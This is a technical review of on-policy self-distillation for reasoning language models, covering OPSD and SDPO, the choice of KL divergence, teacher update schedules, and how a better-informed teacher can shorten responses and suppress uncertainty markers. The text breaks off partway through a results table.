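# Distillation from a moving or self-generated teacher: shortened responses, style drift and suppressed uncertainty

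## Training a model on its own responses with a better-informed copy as teacher

On-policy self-distillation trains a language model on text it has just written, using a second copy of the model to supply the targets. The second copy has extra information in its prompt, such as the solution to the problem or the error message from a failed program, so it should predict the next word of a good answer better than the first copy can. Training moves the first copy's predictions towards the second's at every word. Two groups proposed versions of the method within days of each other in January 2026. By August, a critical review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), put the number of works on it at more than two hundred.

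A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary (about 150,000 tokens in the Qwen3 models used in much of this research). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Training methods differ in whose text they use and in how much information they give the model about each token.

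### Imitation, reward and distillation

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect good answers from people or a stronger model and raise the probability of each token in them, which gives the model a training signal at every token. But in training, the model only continues correct text written by others. In use it continues its own text, so after an early mistake it has to work from a kind of text it hasn't trained on. This mismatch, called exposure bias, gets worse in longer responses because errors compound.

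Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch by grading the model's own answers. The usual method for mathematics and code, and the usual baseline for self-distillation, is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of responses and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a wrong answer of five thousand tokens with a single arithmetic slip gets the same negative advantage at the slip as at all the sound steps around it. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero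 and the model learns nothing from the question, however much compute it took to generate the responses.

On-policy distillation trains a model, called the student, on its own responses and gives it a target at every token. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the student, and "on-policy" means that the rollouts come from the student as it currently stands. A second model, the teacher, processes each rollout and produces its own next-token probabilities at each position, which become the student's targets. Thinking Machines Lab's engineering write-up *On-Policy Distillation* compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where the only feedback is who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, who plays from positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having an engine grade every move the learner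 makes.

The same write-up quotes results from the Qwen3 technical report that explain the enthusiasm for on-policy distillation. A model trained by imitation scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of thirty problems from an American school mathematics competition. Starting from that model, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe on-policy distillation or something close to it.

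On-policy distillation in this form needs a separate and usually larger teacher model running alongside the student throughout training. A developer trying to improve the strongest model available has no such teacher.

### A teacher that differs only in its prompt

In self-distillation, the teacher is the student's own network, with current or earlier weights. Its advantage comes from privileged context, meaning material in its prompt that the student's prompt lacks, rather than from greater capability. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such context can improve accuracy. They picked 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in one to four of eight tries. The model averaged 30% on its own and 98% with a full solution in the prompt.

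It is not very surprising that a model answers correctly when it has the solution in its prompt, since it can copy the answer. Self-distillation assumes that such a model also gives better probabilities for each next token of an attempt written without the solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defends this assumption by analogy with human study. Making sense of a known answer is easier than finding one, so the better-informed copy should be able to evaluate the other copy's attempt. Nothing guarantees this, and a token can also become more probable merely because it suits the solution's phrasing.

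### One training step

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their prompts with a toy problem that asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. One training step on this problem would go as follows.

The student receives only the problem and generates a rollout. This is the slow part because the tokens must be generated one at a time.

The same network acts as the teacher when given a longer prompt containing the problem, the reference solution (the derivative is 6x + 2, which gives 14) and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way after understanding that solution. The student's rollout follows, unchanged. One forward pass gives the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position in the rollout, so the teacher doesn't generate any text. The instruction only serves to make an attempt at the problem a natural continuation of the prompt. The student's probabilities at the same positions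 come from a pass with only the problem as the prompt.

At every position, theentire teacher and student probabilities are conditioned on what the student has written so far, including its mistakes. This limits what the teacher can correct. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example, with a large external teacher, in which the student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that begin the misguided phrases receive heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer receives none because it is predictable from the preceding arithmetic.

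The training code then measures the gap between the two distributions at each position, averages it over the rollout and the batch, and updates the weights to reduce it. The code treats the teacher's probabilities as constants, which is called a stop-gradient, so only the student learns. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that without a stop-gradient, training could reduce the gap by making the teacher's predictions ignore the extra context. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not check whether the student's answer was right.

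### Forward KL, reverse KL and the push on each token

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. Write S(v) for the student's probability of token v at some position, and T(v) for the teacher's. Then, summing over the vocabulary:

forward KL = Σ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) )

reverse KL = Σ S(v) · log( S(v) / T(v) )

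Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it grows when the student assigns low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it grows when the student assigns high probability to a token that is unlikely under the teacher. An invented example with a three-token vocabulary illustrates the difference. The teacher assigns probability 0.49 to each of the first two tokens, which are good continuations, and 0.02 to the third, which is a bad one. One student concentrates its probability on the first token, and another spreads its probability evenly over all three.

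| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Under forward KL, the even student is much closer to the teacher, although it puts a third of its probability on the bad token. Under reverse KL, the student that drops one of the two good continuations is closer. Forward KL is therefore called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with a mixture of both, and its behavior falls between the two.

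For forward KL the push on each token has a very simple form. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit for token v is S(v) − T(v), the student's probability minus the teacher's. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a logit rises where the student's probability is too low and falls where it is too high. Suppose that after some line of working the only candidates are "so", "wait" and "then":

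| Token | Student | Teacher | Gradient | Student after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.58 |
| wait | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 | 0.23 |
| then | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The last column assumes a step of size 1 applied directly to the logits. Real updates are far smaller and change weights that all positions share. The probability of "then" falls slightly despite its zero gradient because the probabilities must add up to one. Reverse KL has a more complicated derivative, S(v) · [log( S(v) / T(v) ) − reverse KL], which here comes to −0.25, +0.28 and −0.03. With either loss, "wait" loses probability whichever of the three tokens the student wrote at that position.

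This full-vocabulary version uses a lot of memory because a rollout of 1,024 tokens needs two tables of roughly 150 million probabilities each. Hübotter and colleagues keep only the student's 20 or 100 most likely tokens, depending on the experiment, plus one term for the remainder. Thinking Machines Lab scores only the token the student wrote, using log( T(v) / S(v) ). In the example, the score is −1.10 if the student wrote "wait" and +0.34 if it wrote "so". Zhao and colleagues compared the full-vocabulary and single-token versions on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 84.1% of AIME 2025 after full-vocabulary training and 82.1% after single-token training, a difference of less than one problem out of thirty.

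### OPSD and SDPO

Zhao and colleagues' method is called OPSD. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the initial model that also sees the reference solution. The loss is forward KL divergence, with a cap on how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute. The choice of forward KL rests on one comparison, on AIME 2025 with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. The model scored 36.7% before training and, after 50 steps, 43.9% with forward KL, 37.5% with reverse KL and 36.9% with Jensen–Shannon divergence.

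OPSD appeals to users because it needs little generated text. The student writes one rollout per problem, which the code cuts off at 1,024 tokens, and training lasts 100 steps. The GRPO runs in the same paper used eight rollouts per problem of up to 16,000 tokens each. The two methods did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model. Averaging the best checkpoint for each of three competitions, OPSD reached 64.8% and GRPO 64.0%, from a base of 61.8%, though OPSD scored 63.4% at its final step. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, OPSD did clearly better, with 43.4% against 37.7%. OPSD generates fewer tokens, but each step can take longer. Robert and Qader cite timings, at an equalised budget, of 20.6 seconds for an OPSD step on the 8-billion-parameter model against 11.2 for GRPO, and attribute the saving to the smaller number of steps.

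Hübotter and colleagues' method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), needs no reference solutions. The student generates a group of rollouts for each question, as in GRPO, and the environment grades them. If the group contains a success, the teacher's prompt includes that rollout as the correct solution. A successful rollout serves as its own solution. Otherwise, the prompt includes whatever the environment returned, such as a division-by-zero error with its line number. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. The divergence is reverse KL in the coding experiments, where the environment returns text, and Jensen–Shannon in the science and tool-use experiments, where it returns only a score.

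SDPO's best-known result is on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems. Starting from Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a strengthened GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generations. The 7.6-point gap is much larger than the standard deviations across three seeds, which were 0.6 and 0.8 points. Both scores are probably higher than they would be on new problems, because the models were trained on the benchmark's own problems, with feedback from a random half of the tests used for grading.

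### How a self-teacher moves

A frozen teacher keeps the same weights for the whole run. A hard refresh copies the student's weights into the teacher all at once, typically every M steps. Between two copies the teacher stays fixed, and Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, call that stretch the isolation period. An EMA teacher, for exponential moving average, shifts a little after every step:

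teacher weights ← (1 − α) × teacher weights + α × student weights

SDPO's coding runs set α to 0.01 and its other runs to 0.05. At 0.05 the influence of the old weights halves in about 14 steps, and at 0.01 in about 69. With α = 1, or a hard refresh at every step, the teacher always has the student's current weights and differs only in its prompt. Conventions vary, so a setting copied from one paper to another may need converting. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) uses a decay d, where a smaller value makes the teacher follow the student more closely, the reverse of α. Hübotter and colleagues also define a trust-region teacher, which blends the log-probabilities of the initial and current teachers without changing their weights. All these schedules involve a tradeoff between keeping the teacher up to date with the student and keeping it independent.

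The teacher's context can change even when its weights are frozen. In SDPO, the worked solution in the teacher's prompt is one of the student's own recent successes. If those successes become terser, the teacher is conditioned on a terser example, and the target for the next step becomes terser too. Kim and colleagues ran SDPO with frozen teacher weights and used this effect to explain why response length fell sharply and then partly recovered. They argue that once the student's responses had lost about 900 tokens, the solutions in the teacher's prompt carried less information and the teacher's predictions became less confident. A developer can also change the context deliberately, by showing the teacher less of the solution as training proceeds. Robert and Qader complain that people often use loose terms that conflate this with updating the weights, although a run can do either without the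 other.

### Names for the failures

Shortening means that responses lose length, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes with a drop in accuracy. Style drift means that the student's phrasing, connectives and formatting move towards the teacher's, whether or not the substance changes. In suppressed uncertainty, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm" disappear. These words often mark a doubtful step in a reasoning model's output, and Kim and colleagues call their use epistemic verbalization. In runaway length, responses grow until they hit the token limit. In repetition, a response loops over the same phrases and never finishes. When the teacher's weights or context come from the student, each of these effects can reinforce itself, because a pattern the student learns at one step becomes part of the target at a later one.

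The meaning of "collapse" is less settled. Robert and Qader use it to mean that a model can produce a narrower range of reasoning paths, which can happen even while average accuracy rises. Guo and colleagues use "reference collapse" to mean that the teacher is no longer different enough from the student to correct it, and they assess collapse in accuracy separately.

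## Measuring what the token-level signal rewards

In self-distillation, each token's score measures how much the privileged context changes that token's probability, but a developer wants to know how much the token changes the chance of success. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, argues that the first quantity can stand in for the second only after someone has checked that it does. The two can easily differ on wording, because a solution in the privileged context can change the phrasing of every line but the substance of only one or two.

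### The score as mutual information

Suppose that teacher and student have the same weights. Write h for the problem and the response so far, y for a possible next token, c for the privileged context and p for the network's probabilities. The log-ratio of teacher to student probability is then

u(y) = log( p(y | h, c) / p(y | h) )

Bayes' rule turns the numerator into p(c | h, y) · p(y | h) / p(c | h). The factor p(y | h) cancels, which leaves

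u(y) = log( p(c | h, y) / p(c | h) )

This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the context, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, point out. A token scores well if it makes the solution easier to guess from the response so far. Neither expression has a term for correctness. (The Bayes step assumes that the network's predictions with and without the context fit into one joint distribution, which a real network satisfies only roughly. The first expression needs no such assumption.)

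In this invented example of what can go wrong, the student has just finished a line of algebra. The last two columns give its chance of reaching the right answer after each continuation, both if that line was wrong and if it was right.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Score | Success if line wrong | Success if line right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.61 | 40% | 70% |
| Therefore | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 | 10% | 90% |
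| anything else | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 20% | 80% |

The score of −1.61 is the logarithm of one fifth, so "Wait" makes the solution look one fifth as likely, while "Therefore" makes it look twice as likely. With these probabilities, the scores are the same whether the line was right or wrong, although "Wait" is the best continuation if the line was wrong and the worst if it was right. A teacher that detected the mistake would give "Wait" a higher probability, and the score would then be useful. The loss does not distinguish between these two kinds of teacher. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) makes the same point formally for questions with two candidate answers. Swapping which answer counts as correct leaves the divergence between teacher and student unchanged, but it turns a helpful target into a harmful one.

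The ideal teacher would be the student's own distribution conditioned on eventual success. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) derives this teacher, again from Bayes' rule. Its log-ratio to the student is log(success rate after the token / success rate before it). If the line was wrong, the success rate before the token is 21%, so "Wait" would score +0.64 and "Therefore" −0.74. If the line was right, they would score −0.15 and +0.11.

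Changing the divergence does not fix this. In *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradient of reverse KL at a fixed position equals a reinforcement-learning update whose advantage is the log-ratio plus the reverse KL. Adding the reverse KL, which is 0.28 here, makes the average advantage zero and gives −1.33 for "Wait" and +0.97 for "Therefore". They warn that without a check on the final answer, such updates can reinforce plausible tokens in responses that are wrong as a whole. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) notes that under forward KL the signal is the difference in probability. Here that is −0.16 for "Wait" and +0.30 for "Therefore", so "Wait" still becomes less likely and "Therefore" more likely.

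Adding up the scores over a response gives log p(c | problem, response) − log p(c | problem), because the intermediate terms cancel. Shen and colleagues conclude that the scores amount to "potential-based reward shaping", a way of adding intermediate rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. That conclusion looks too strong, because the theorem needs the final term to be the same for every response, and here it is larger for responses that reveal more of the solution. The update also credits each token only with its own score and ignores the later ones. A correct answer that follows the reference solution's route can therefore score higher than an equally correct one that takes another route.

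### An older teacher adds a pull towards the past

If the teacher has older weights than the student, the log-ratio splits into two parts. Write "old" for the teacher's weights and "new" for the student's:

log( p_old(y | h, c) / p_new(y | h) ) = log( p_old(y | h, c) / p_old(y | h) ) + log( p_old(y | h) / p_new(y | h) )

The first part, the context term, is the mutual information from before, computed with the old weights. The second, the lag term, compares the student's past and present predictions from the same prompt. As *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) notes, the lag term does not depend on the privileged context. It is positive for tokens that have become less likely since the teacher was copied from the student and negative for those that have become more likely, so it pulls the student back towards its earlier predictions.

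Suppose training has cut the student's probability of "Wait" from 0.20 to 0.10. With a frozen teacher, the context term is still −1.61, but the lag term is log(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.69, so the total is −0.92. The total reaches zero when the student's probability falls to 0.04. If the developer instead copies the student into the teacher before every update, p_old and p_new are identical, so the lag term is log 1 = 0 for every token and only the context term remains, recomputed with the new weights. If the teacher's probability of "Wait" has also halved, to 0.02, the score is again −1.61 and the student's probability keeps falling.

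The lag term, averaged over the tokens the student samples, equals the negative reverse KL divergence between the student and an earlier version of itself. Reinforcement-learning developers often use the same divergence as a penalty to keep a model near its starting point. It penalizes a newly learned correct step as much as a new mannerism.

The teacher's update schedule determines how old the weights are that the student is pulled toward. For an EMA teacher with α = 0.05, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives a mean weight age of 19 updates. For a hard refresh every M steps, Guo and colleagues calculate a mean lag of (M − 1)/2 steps, or 24.5 steps for M = 50. With a frozen teacher, the age grows throughout the run. How far the predictions move over a given lag depends on the learning rate and the data. One extra forward pass, using the teacher's weights and the student's prompt, measures the lag term directly.

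The context term can include more than the effect of the solution. Zhao and colleagues turn Qwen3's "thinking mode" off for the student and on for the teacher, which changes the style of the text even without a solution. A pass with the teacher's full prompt minus the solution separates the two effects.

### Where the signal lands

Zhao and colleagues used keyword lists to sort tokens by type and computed the mean forward KL for each type. They found the following in the configuration they chose for training.

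| Qwen3 model | Stylistic | Mathematical | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 8B | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The gap between teacher and student is six to thirteen times larger on stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones, which is why OPSD caps the loss. The difference persists when both copies are in thinking mode (0.42 to 0.51 on stylistic tokens, 0.04 to 0.09 on mathematical ones). But the averages cover only ten problems, and the stylistic list mixes "wait", "maybe" and "hmm" with "therefore", "so", "first" and "huge". In the invented example these words get opposite scores, and KL has no sign, so the table can't show whether training will remove doubt, add connectives or do both.

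Kim and colleagues looked at uncertainty markers separately. Every form they list had a KL above the mean of 0.076, from 1.9 times the mean for the most common form of "Wait" (15,000 occurrences) to 6.8 times for one form of "Hmm" (542 occurrences). The forms with large ratios are rare, so weighting all the listed forms by frequency gives an average of about 2.3 times the mean.

Some of this excess arises because markers appear where many continuations are plausible, and two distributions have more room to differ there than in the middle of a long number. Kim and colleagues report an average entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) of 1.34 at markers, about 3.5 times the overall average. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* finds that the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy account for 57 to 71% of the total absolute advantage, and that the score is least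 informative about the quality of the reasoning at those tokens. A fair test would compare markers with other tokens of similar entropy.

Shen and colleagues scored the tokens in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's responses to AIME 2025 problems. "Wait", "Let", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" got strongly negative scores, while "Given", "Assign" and "holds" got strongly positive ones. Some scores fell below −20, meaning that the solution had cut the probability of a token the student wrote by a factor of almost half a billion. A handful of such scores can outweigh those of a page of ordinary tokens.

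The same imbalance appears in code, though there it doesn't involve words that express doubt. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* found that in 45 to 71% of cases, the position of greatest disagreement in code-generation responses fell on material unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments and docstrings (the descriptive text at the top of a function). The token at that position was the primary cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases.

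SDPO's best-known success is on code, even though this result might suggest that the signal is useless there. The same study offers an explanation. When the teacher wrote the rest of the program from the peak position, 13.3% of the attempts succeeded. When the researchers replaced only that token with the teacher's choice and let the student continue, 9.9% did. A comment can set the plan for the code that follows, so changing a word in it may change the program, and this can help even when the new word is a poor local correction.

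*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds substantial noise in teachers' scores, because the teacher is scoring text it would not have written. It attributes the gains from distillation mainly to suppressing low-probability tokens, which a method without any teacher can also do. Higher accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that the token scores were right.

### Comparing the signal with an ideal gradient

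In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether the teacher's signal favors tokens that lead to correct answers. They sampled 200 responses per question and arranged them as a tree that branches wherever the responses diverge. They then generated more continuations from selected branches, aiming for 100 per important token, and recorded how often each token led to a correct answer.

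The success rates define an ideal gradient. For each token it is

S(v) · ( success rate after v − average success rate at this point )

where S(v) is the student's probability. The distillation gradient has the same form, with the log-ratio of teacher to student probability in place of the success rate. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is +1 if distillation pushes in exactly the ideal direction, 0 if the push is irrelevant to success and −1 if it is exactly backwards. In the invented example above, the same teacher scores −0.98 if the line of algebra was wrong and above +0.99 if it was right.

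On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the mean alignment over eight teachers was +0.027 for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and +0.026 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Alignment scores at individual positions varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.83 to 0.91. Each of the eight teachers pushed the student in the right general direction at only 50 to 53% of positions.

With one correct solution in its prompt, the smaller model's accuracy on BoolQ rose from 78.5% to 98.5%, but its alignment as a teacher was 0.047. This weakens the argument that a model which can answer correctly must also judge each step well.

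The near-zero averages need careful interpretation. If only two tokens are considered, raising one lowers the other, so the score is close to +1 or −1 even when the choice barely matters. The success rates are also noisy. Armandpour and colleagues accepted tokens with as few as 20 continuations, for which the standard error can be 11 percentage points, enough to flip the sign when two tokens are about equally good. Weighting positions by how much the choice affects success is more informative. For the smaller student on BoolQ, the weighted alignment was 0.110 on wrong responses and 0.046 on right ones. Wrong responses had the higher weighted alignment in all four combinations of student and benchmark, presumably because the teacher has little to correct in a response that is already succeeding.

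A developer could hardly pick out the useful positions just by looking for large disagreements, because the rank correlation between divergence and alignment within a response stayed below 0.05. Keeping only the positions with positive alignment would raise the average signal ten- to fifteenfold while retaining about half the tokens, but that calculation selects positions by the same quantity it then averages. The result is therefore the gain possible with perfect knowledge of alignment, which no training run has.

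For the same reason, the alignment score can only be computed after the fact. Computing it requires estimating how responses turn out after each possible token, which took 45,000 to 200,000 extra continuations per question and about 72 GPU-days for the whole study. The results hold only for the student that produced them, because an update changes its chances of success everywhere. Tokens that the student never samples get no score. A developer who had the success rates could also train on the ideal gradient directly, without a teacher, and Armandpour and colleagues show that a GRPO variant without length normalization already follows that gradient on average. The score is useful for comparing teachers on a sample of questions, but this training-free comparison doesn't establish whether a teacher with an alignment of 0.05 produces a better student than one with 0.02.

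### Reversing the update

If the score has the wrong sign for reasoning, flipping it should help. Shen and colleagues tried this with a method called AntiSD, which adds a term to GRPO's advantage that moves the student away from the better-informed teacher. The term is

½ · ( log 2 − log(1 + e^u) )

where u is the log-ratio. In the running example "Wait" gets +0.26 and "Therefore" gets −0.20, before scaling by a weight of 0.5. The bonus can't exceed 0.35 however negative u becomes, so the extreme scores below −20 do no special damage. A gate switches the term off when the teacher's median entropy drops below 93% of its starting value.

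They trained five models on mathematics for up to 200 steps. The table gives the average accuracy over five benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. "Ordinary" means GRPO plus the usual self-distillation term.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Ordinary | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 57.4 | 30.6 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.6 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 62.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.4 | 43.0 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
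| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 62.0 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5 | 59.1 | 34.5 | 66.8 |

Moving the student away from a teacher that has the answer beats moving it towards that teacher on every model, and beats plain GRPO by 2.1 to 11.5 points. The mutual-information account appears to predict this result correctly.

But the comparison changes two things at once. The ordinary term is the raw log-ratio, which is unbounded, while the reversed one has a bounded shape. An ablation on Qwen3-4B-Instruct comes closer to isolating the sign, because it reverses the raw log-ratio. That run peaked at 49.5%, only 3.6 points above the ordinary version and still below GRPO. So the sign alone doesn't account for the 62.8%. (The corresponding row for Qwen3-8B repeats the ordinary run's figures in every column, which looks like a copying error, so it is safer to set it aside.)

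The prompt may also have misled the teacher. It puts the verified solution under the heading "Your previous attempt", followed by the verdict on the student's actual response. Whenever the student was wrong, the prompt therefore shows a correct solution followed by "Your answer is incorrect". Shen and colleagues describe the contrast as deliberate, but a model could easily take the solution to be the wrong answer. Moving the student away from the teacher might then help simply because the teacher was misinformed.

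Other ablations show that the reversed method is fragile. Without the gate, both smaller Qwen models collapsed in accuracy near step 90, while Olmo-3-7B-Instruct finished its run without trouble. When the teacher was removed and the student's own log-probability was used in place of the comparison, all three models collapsed within about 70 steps. This rules out one crude alternative to the teacher's information. A more informative control would keep the teacher but give it the solution to an unrelated problem.

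The mutual-information account is also a poor guide to the form a failure takes. It suggests that responses will become shorter and more confident. In the ordinary runs, entropy did fall on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but around step 80 the responses grew to the 32,000-token limit and the reward dropped to zero. On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, entropy rose instead.

An experiment that used no teacher gives better evidence that expressing less uncertainty lowers accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO and gave ten uncertainty markers an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and less accurate, as under SDPO, though less severely. This is evidence that suppressing markers can cause harm, but not that it always will, because SDPO also removes markers in chemistry, where accuracy rises.

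The account therefore predicts which tokens a given teacher will make more or less likely, and this can be checked before training. Whether these changes harm the student depends on how much it needs those tokens for the problems it will face, which the log-ratio does not measure. On harm, the account has mostly described failures that people had already seen.

### Auditing a teacher before training

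The cheaper parts of these studies combine into a check that needs a few hundred rollouts and no weight updates.

1. **Sample.** Take about 50 problems that the student sometimes solves and draw eight rollouts for each, with the prompt, temperature and length limit of the planned run. Grade all 400.

2. **Score each rollout with four prompts.** Use the student's prompt, the teacher's prompt with the solution, the teacher's prompt without it, and the teacher's prompt with the solution to a different problem. Robert and Qader recommend empty and random context as controls for training experiments, and they work just as well here. The second score minus the third isolates the solution's effect from the template's. If an unrelated solution produces much the same scores as the right one, the teacher is mostly rewarding the style of worked solutions. If the teacher starts from different weights,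 add a pass with those weights and the student's prompt to measure the lag term.

3. **Break the scores down by token type.** Separate uncertainty markers from connectives such as "therefore", and both from numbers, formatting and comments. For each type, record the mean score with its sign and its share of the total absolute score. Compare types within bands of similar student entropy. Look at the most extreme scores individually, because a few may dominate the update.

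4. **Test the scores against correctness.** For each problem with both right and wrong rollouts, compare their mean scores per token, and count how often the right one scores higher. Half the time is chance level. Leave out the final answer, which a teacher with the solution can grade by simple matching, and compare responses of similar length.

5. **Look for circular feedback.** In SDPO a successful rollout can serve as its own solution, so the teacher's prompt contains the very text under evaluation. The same problem arises if a critic wrote the feedback after reading that rollout. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* asks whether the score then merely reflects agreement with the feedback's own description. Rescore these cases with a solution or feedback from another rollout in the group and see how much of the signal survives.

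6. **Try some substitutions.** Choose 40 positions with large disagreements, half of them at uncertainty markers and half elsewhere. At each one, generate 16 continuations from the student's token and 16 from the teacher's most likely token, and compare the success rates. This takes 1,280 partial responses, a small fraction of what Armandpour and colleagues needed for a single question. Individual positions will be too noisy to interpret. For the average over all 40, sampling error alone is at most about 5.5 points either way, at 95% confidence.

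No study has established passing scores for such an audit, so the results are most useful for comparing candidate teachers. The clearest warning would be a teacher giving strongly negative scores to markers in wrong rollouts, at positions where replacing the marker lowers the success rate. In that case, the developer should change the teacher's context before training.

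## Choosing what the teacher is shown

For models that reason at length, a complete worked solution is often a poor choice of context for the teacher. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher predicts text that expresses very little doubt. The student learns to write just as confidently, but without the solution that justified the teacher's confidence. Other kinds of context seem to do less damage, but the studies that compare them are small, and in some of them material from a different problem works almost as well as material from the right one.

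### Richer context, less doubt

Kim and colleagues used the 100 problems described earlier to compare prompts that gave a model different amounts of help. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes a long chain of reasoning followed by a short final write-up. The first prompt contained only the problem. The second added a full correct response, including its reasoning. The third added only the write-up from that response, about 640 tokens. The fourth added a response that the model had written earlier, when it could see the full solution. They counted how often the model used ten uncertainty markers, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

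| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response written with the solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the responses were a seventh as long and had a twentieth of the markers, so the shorter length explains only part of the drop in markers. The model's predictions also became more concentrated, with average entropy falling from 0.385 to 0.218.

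The second row is the most useful for choosing a context. The write-up includes the answer and a brief, polished derivation, yet it removed only an eighth of the markers. Evidently, neither the answer nor a confident example in the prompt is enough to suppress this model's expressions of doubt. The large drop occurs when the model is given detailed reasoning that it can follow step by step.

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how much the context c reveals about an ideal response y* to the problem x:

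I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

H is entropy, so this quantity is how much the context reduces uncertainty about the ideal response. The full solution must rank highest because the write-up and the rewritten response both come from it. The mathematics doesn't require the write-up to rank below the rewritten response, so that part of the ranking fits the results without predicting them.

The helped model also wrote these responses itself, whereas in self-distillation the teacher only scores the student's text. The table therefore shows the direction of a context's effect, but not how large the effect will be after training.

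### Training on the confident responses

To test whether expressing less doubt affected accuracy, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on 800 correct responses written without help and on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in the prompt. The unguided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
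|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unguided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Wrong answers can't explain the damage, because every training response was correct. But the guided responses lack more than markers. They also lack thousands of tokens of checking, false starts and alternative methods, and this experiment can't separate the words from the work they introduce. (The GRPO run that penalized markers directly, described earlier, comes closer to doing so.)

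On-policy training produced a weaker version of the same pattern. Kim and colleagues ran SDPO on a varied set of about 14,000 mathematics problems, with a teacher frozen at the initial weights, and tested the students on competition problems outside the training set.

| Student | Teacher's context | SDPO on AIME 2024 | GRPO on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Full solution | about 41% lower | 54.7 to 56.0 |
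| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Write-up only | smaller drop, still below the start | 54.7 to 56.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Full solution | about 12% lower | roughly stable |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Write-up only | gradual decline | roughly stable |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Full solution | 25 to 23 | large gain |

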